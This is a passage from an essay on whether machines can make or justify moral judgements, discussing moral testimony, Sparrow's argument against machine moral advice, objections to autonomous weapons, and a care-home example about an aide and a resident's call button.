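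A detector needs to respond to the right thing, and people need evidence that it does. Whether this amounts to understanding is a further question. Smoke alarms are trustworthy partly because engineers understand them and know that shower steam can set them off. If researchers could establish which features produce a detector's output, they could provide the understanding instead of the detector.

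*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) objects that existing ways of measuring competence, including those of Haas and colleagues, still use human judgements as a baseline, which is awkward when people disagree. It proposes measuring structural conditions instead, before anyone decides which values a system should have. A structural test can expose a model that contradicts itself. But the slave-trading merchant's judgements might have been entirely coherent, so such a test could only supplement moral criticism.

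### Taking a detector's word for it

When people believe what someone tells them, they rely on that person's good record without much understanding. If a trusted colleague tells the manager that Mrs Tanner's button is on the windowsill, the manager is justified in believing it without going to look. Trusting a detector with an equally good record seems just as justified.

Many philosophers think that moral testimony is different. In an example from Alison Hills's "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral questions. Without thinking them through, she believes a reliable friend who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Her belief may be true, and she may even know it. But she doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong, so she couldn't explain it to anyone or work out whether eating eggs is wrong too.

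A manager who accepted "the aide did wrong" from a detector would be in Eleanor's position. The aide would suffer for it, because if she asked what she had done, the manager could only say that the system had flagged her. She could not defend herself against that, but she could easily respond to "you left Mrs Tanner with no way to call", perhaps by mentioning the electrician. Believing a feature the detector reports does less harm to understanding, because the manager can still think about why the feature matters.

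Deferring to someone else's moral judgement is sometimes reasonable. A manager who knows she dislikes this aide might let a fair-minded colleague decide. But she would need grounds for thinking the colleague judges well, and such grounds are harder to get for verdicts than for features. She can check whether someone is good at spotting unreachable buttons by walking round the rooms, but to check whether someone's moral verdicts are usually right, she has to compare them with verdicts she already trusts. If the colleague's past verdicts often survived when new facts came out, that would show that the colleague asks good questions, but it would not reveal a prejudice the two of them shared.

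People's willingness to trust a machine is a poor guide to whether its judgement is justified. *A moral Turing test* reports experiments in which participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by people and some by language models. Participants guessed the source better than chance but were right less than 75 per cent of the time. Overall they did not prefer the human justifications, and in particularly hard moral scenarios they favoured the machines'. Yet they agreed less with any judgement they believed came from a machine, whoever had written it. A manager may therefore reject a good point because they think a machine wrote it, or accept a bad one because it reads well.

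A machine can itself depend on testimony. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that an artificial system could in principle respond to moral reasons, and describes a "moral decision machine" as an example. He thinks this machine would still not be responsible for its actions, because it would rely on moral deference. A manager who defers to a system trained on crowdworkers' labels is indirectly deferring to the crowdworkers. She might well trust the system less if she thought of it that way.

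### Whether a machine can judge at all

Some philosophers think that a machine's moral verdict would not be worth accepting however good its record. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) builds on Raimond Gaita's work and imagines that Adam must decide whether doctors should go to great lengths to save his father, who is in a coma. If they do, his father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. If they don't, he will probably die and his organs could save three people. Adam loves his father and cannot decide. He consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethics experts with astounding accuracy, follows its advice, and sleeps well.

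Sparrow expects readers to find Adam's behaviour shallow. He compares it with two cases where relying on others seems fine. Brian uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles lets a reliable engineer decide what is wrong with his car. If the advice is bad, Brian and Charles can tell themselves that they acted sensibly, but Adam can't, because any remorse he feels will be about his own decision.

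Sparrow's explanation comes to roughly this:

1. A mathematical or engineering problem is the same problem whoever has it, so someone else can solve it for me.
2. A moral dilemma belongs to a particular person, who remains responsible for the decision whatever advice she takes.
3. The weight of moral advice depends partly on the adviser's life and character, and on whether she can stand behind her words.
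4. Machines have no lives of the kind that could give their words this weight, and no faces or bodies expressive enough to distinguish real remorse from a pretence of it.
5. So machines can neither give moral advice with authority nor face moral dilemmas of their own.

Sparrow does not conclude that morality is subjective. Adam can get the answer wrong, and approving of his own choice won't make it right. But Sparrow thinks shallowness and sentimentality are themselves ways of being wrong about a moral matter, not just things that make a wrong answer more likely. Adam's thinking would therefore be defective even if the app had recommended the right decision.

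The second premise is convincing. If the manager dismisses an innocent aide relying on a detector, she has wronged the aide and can't shift the blame to the software. The third premise is more doubtful. Judith Thomson's story about the violinist changed the minds of readers who knew nothing about her life. Sparrow accepts that anyone, or a book, can supply a new way of framing a problem, but he adds that such advice often fails to move people. That may be true of advice about a dying father, but in the case of room 14, a well-framed comparison could be all the manager needs, and it would be no worse if it came from a machine.

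Sparrow's argument also does not apply to most of what a detector does. Adam may properly ask the doctors what his father's life would be like, because this is a factual question that bears on a moral one. "Can she reach the button?" is the same kind of question. Sparrow objects to a machine moving from the features to the verdict, a step he thinks a person must always take.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The first is that good moral decisions require moral judgement, which no one can reduce to a list of rules for a computer to follow. They suggest that moral judgement may require the ability to perceive certain facts as moral considerations, or to have moral experiences. The objection is weaker against learned detectors, which don't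 follow rules written by programmers. Even if morality can't be codified, such a machine might still apply moral words well. But if judgement requires experience, training on more examples may not help. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) describe the related worry that robots will lack capacities such as empathy as common and plausible.

Their second objection would apply even to a machine that always made the right choice. They imagine a man who hates an ethnic group and longs to kill its members. He enlists when his country enters a just war against them, obeys every rule of war, and kills only legitimate targets. Most people would still be disturbed to see him sent, because he acts for terrible reasons. Purves and colleagues argue that a machine, though it has no hatred, would not act for the right reasons either, so something is missing when it decides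 to kill.

One reply is that acting for the right reasons may require less than it seems to. *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* describes Nomy Arpaly's view, which philosophers often illustrate with Huckleberry Finn. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. On Arpaly's view, he can still deserve credit if he responds to the features that make helping Jim right because he cares about them for their own sake, even if he doesn't think of them as moral. A machine that responded to Mrs Tanner's helplessness without the concept of wrongness would resemble Huck in this respect. But Huck also cares about Jim, whereas a detector that flags the call button does not seem to care about anything.

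The objection about reasons applies to acting, so it has little bearing on a detector that only sends flags to a manager. It would matter if the company let the system suspend aides automatically, because an aide could then lose a week's pay without anyone having had a reason, good or bad, for the suspension.

Railton asks that artificial systems be reliably sensitive to ethically relevant features, a requirement that does not depend on settling whether machines can be moral agents. He thinks how sensitive they can be will largely determine how people can use them responsibly. The need for this sensitivity grows as these systems take on social roles, which is the theme of Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems*. Sparks sets a higher bar for machines that are both generally intelligent and good, which he thinks would have to make their own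 moral judgements.

Suppose either of two robots could clear Mrs Tanner's bedside table in the care home. The first puts everything on the windowsill. The second leaves the call button where she can reach it, and alerts a nurse if the button doesn't work. Neither can feel remorse, and on Sparrow's view neither faces a moral dilemma, but Mrs Tanner is much safer with the second. If it does leave her without her button, the people who built it and the people who put it in her room will be accountable.
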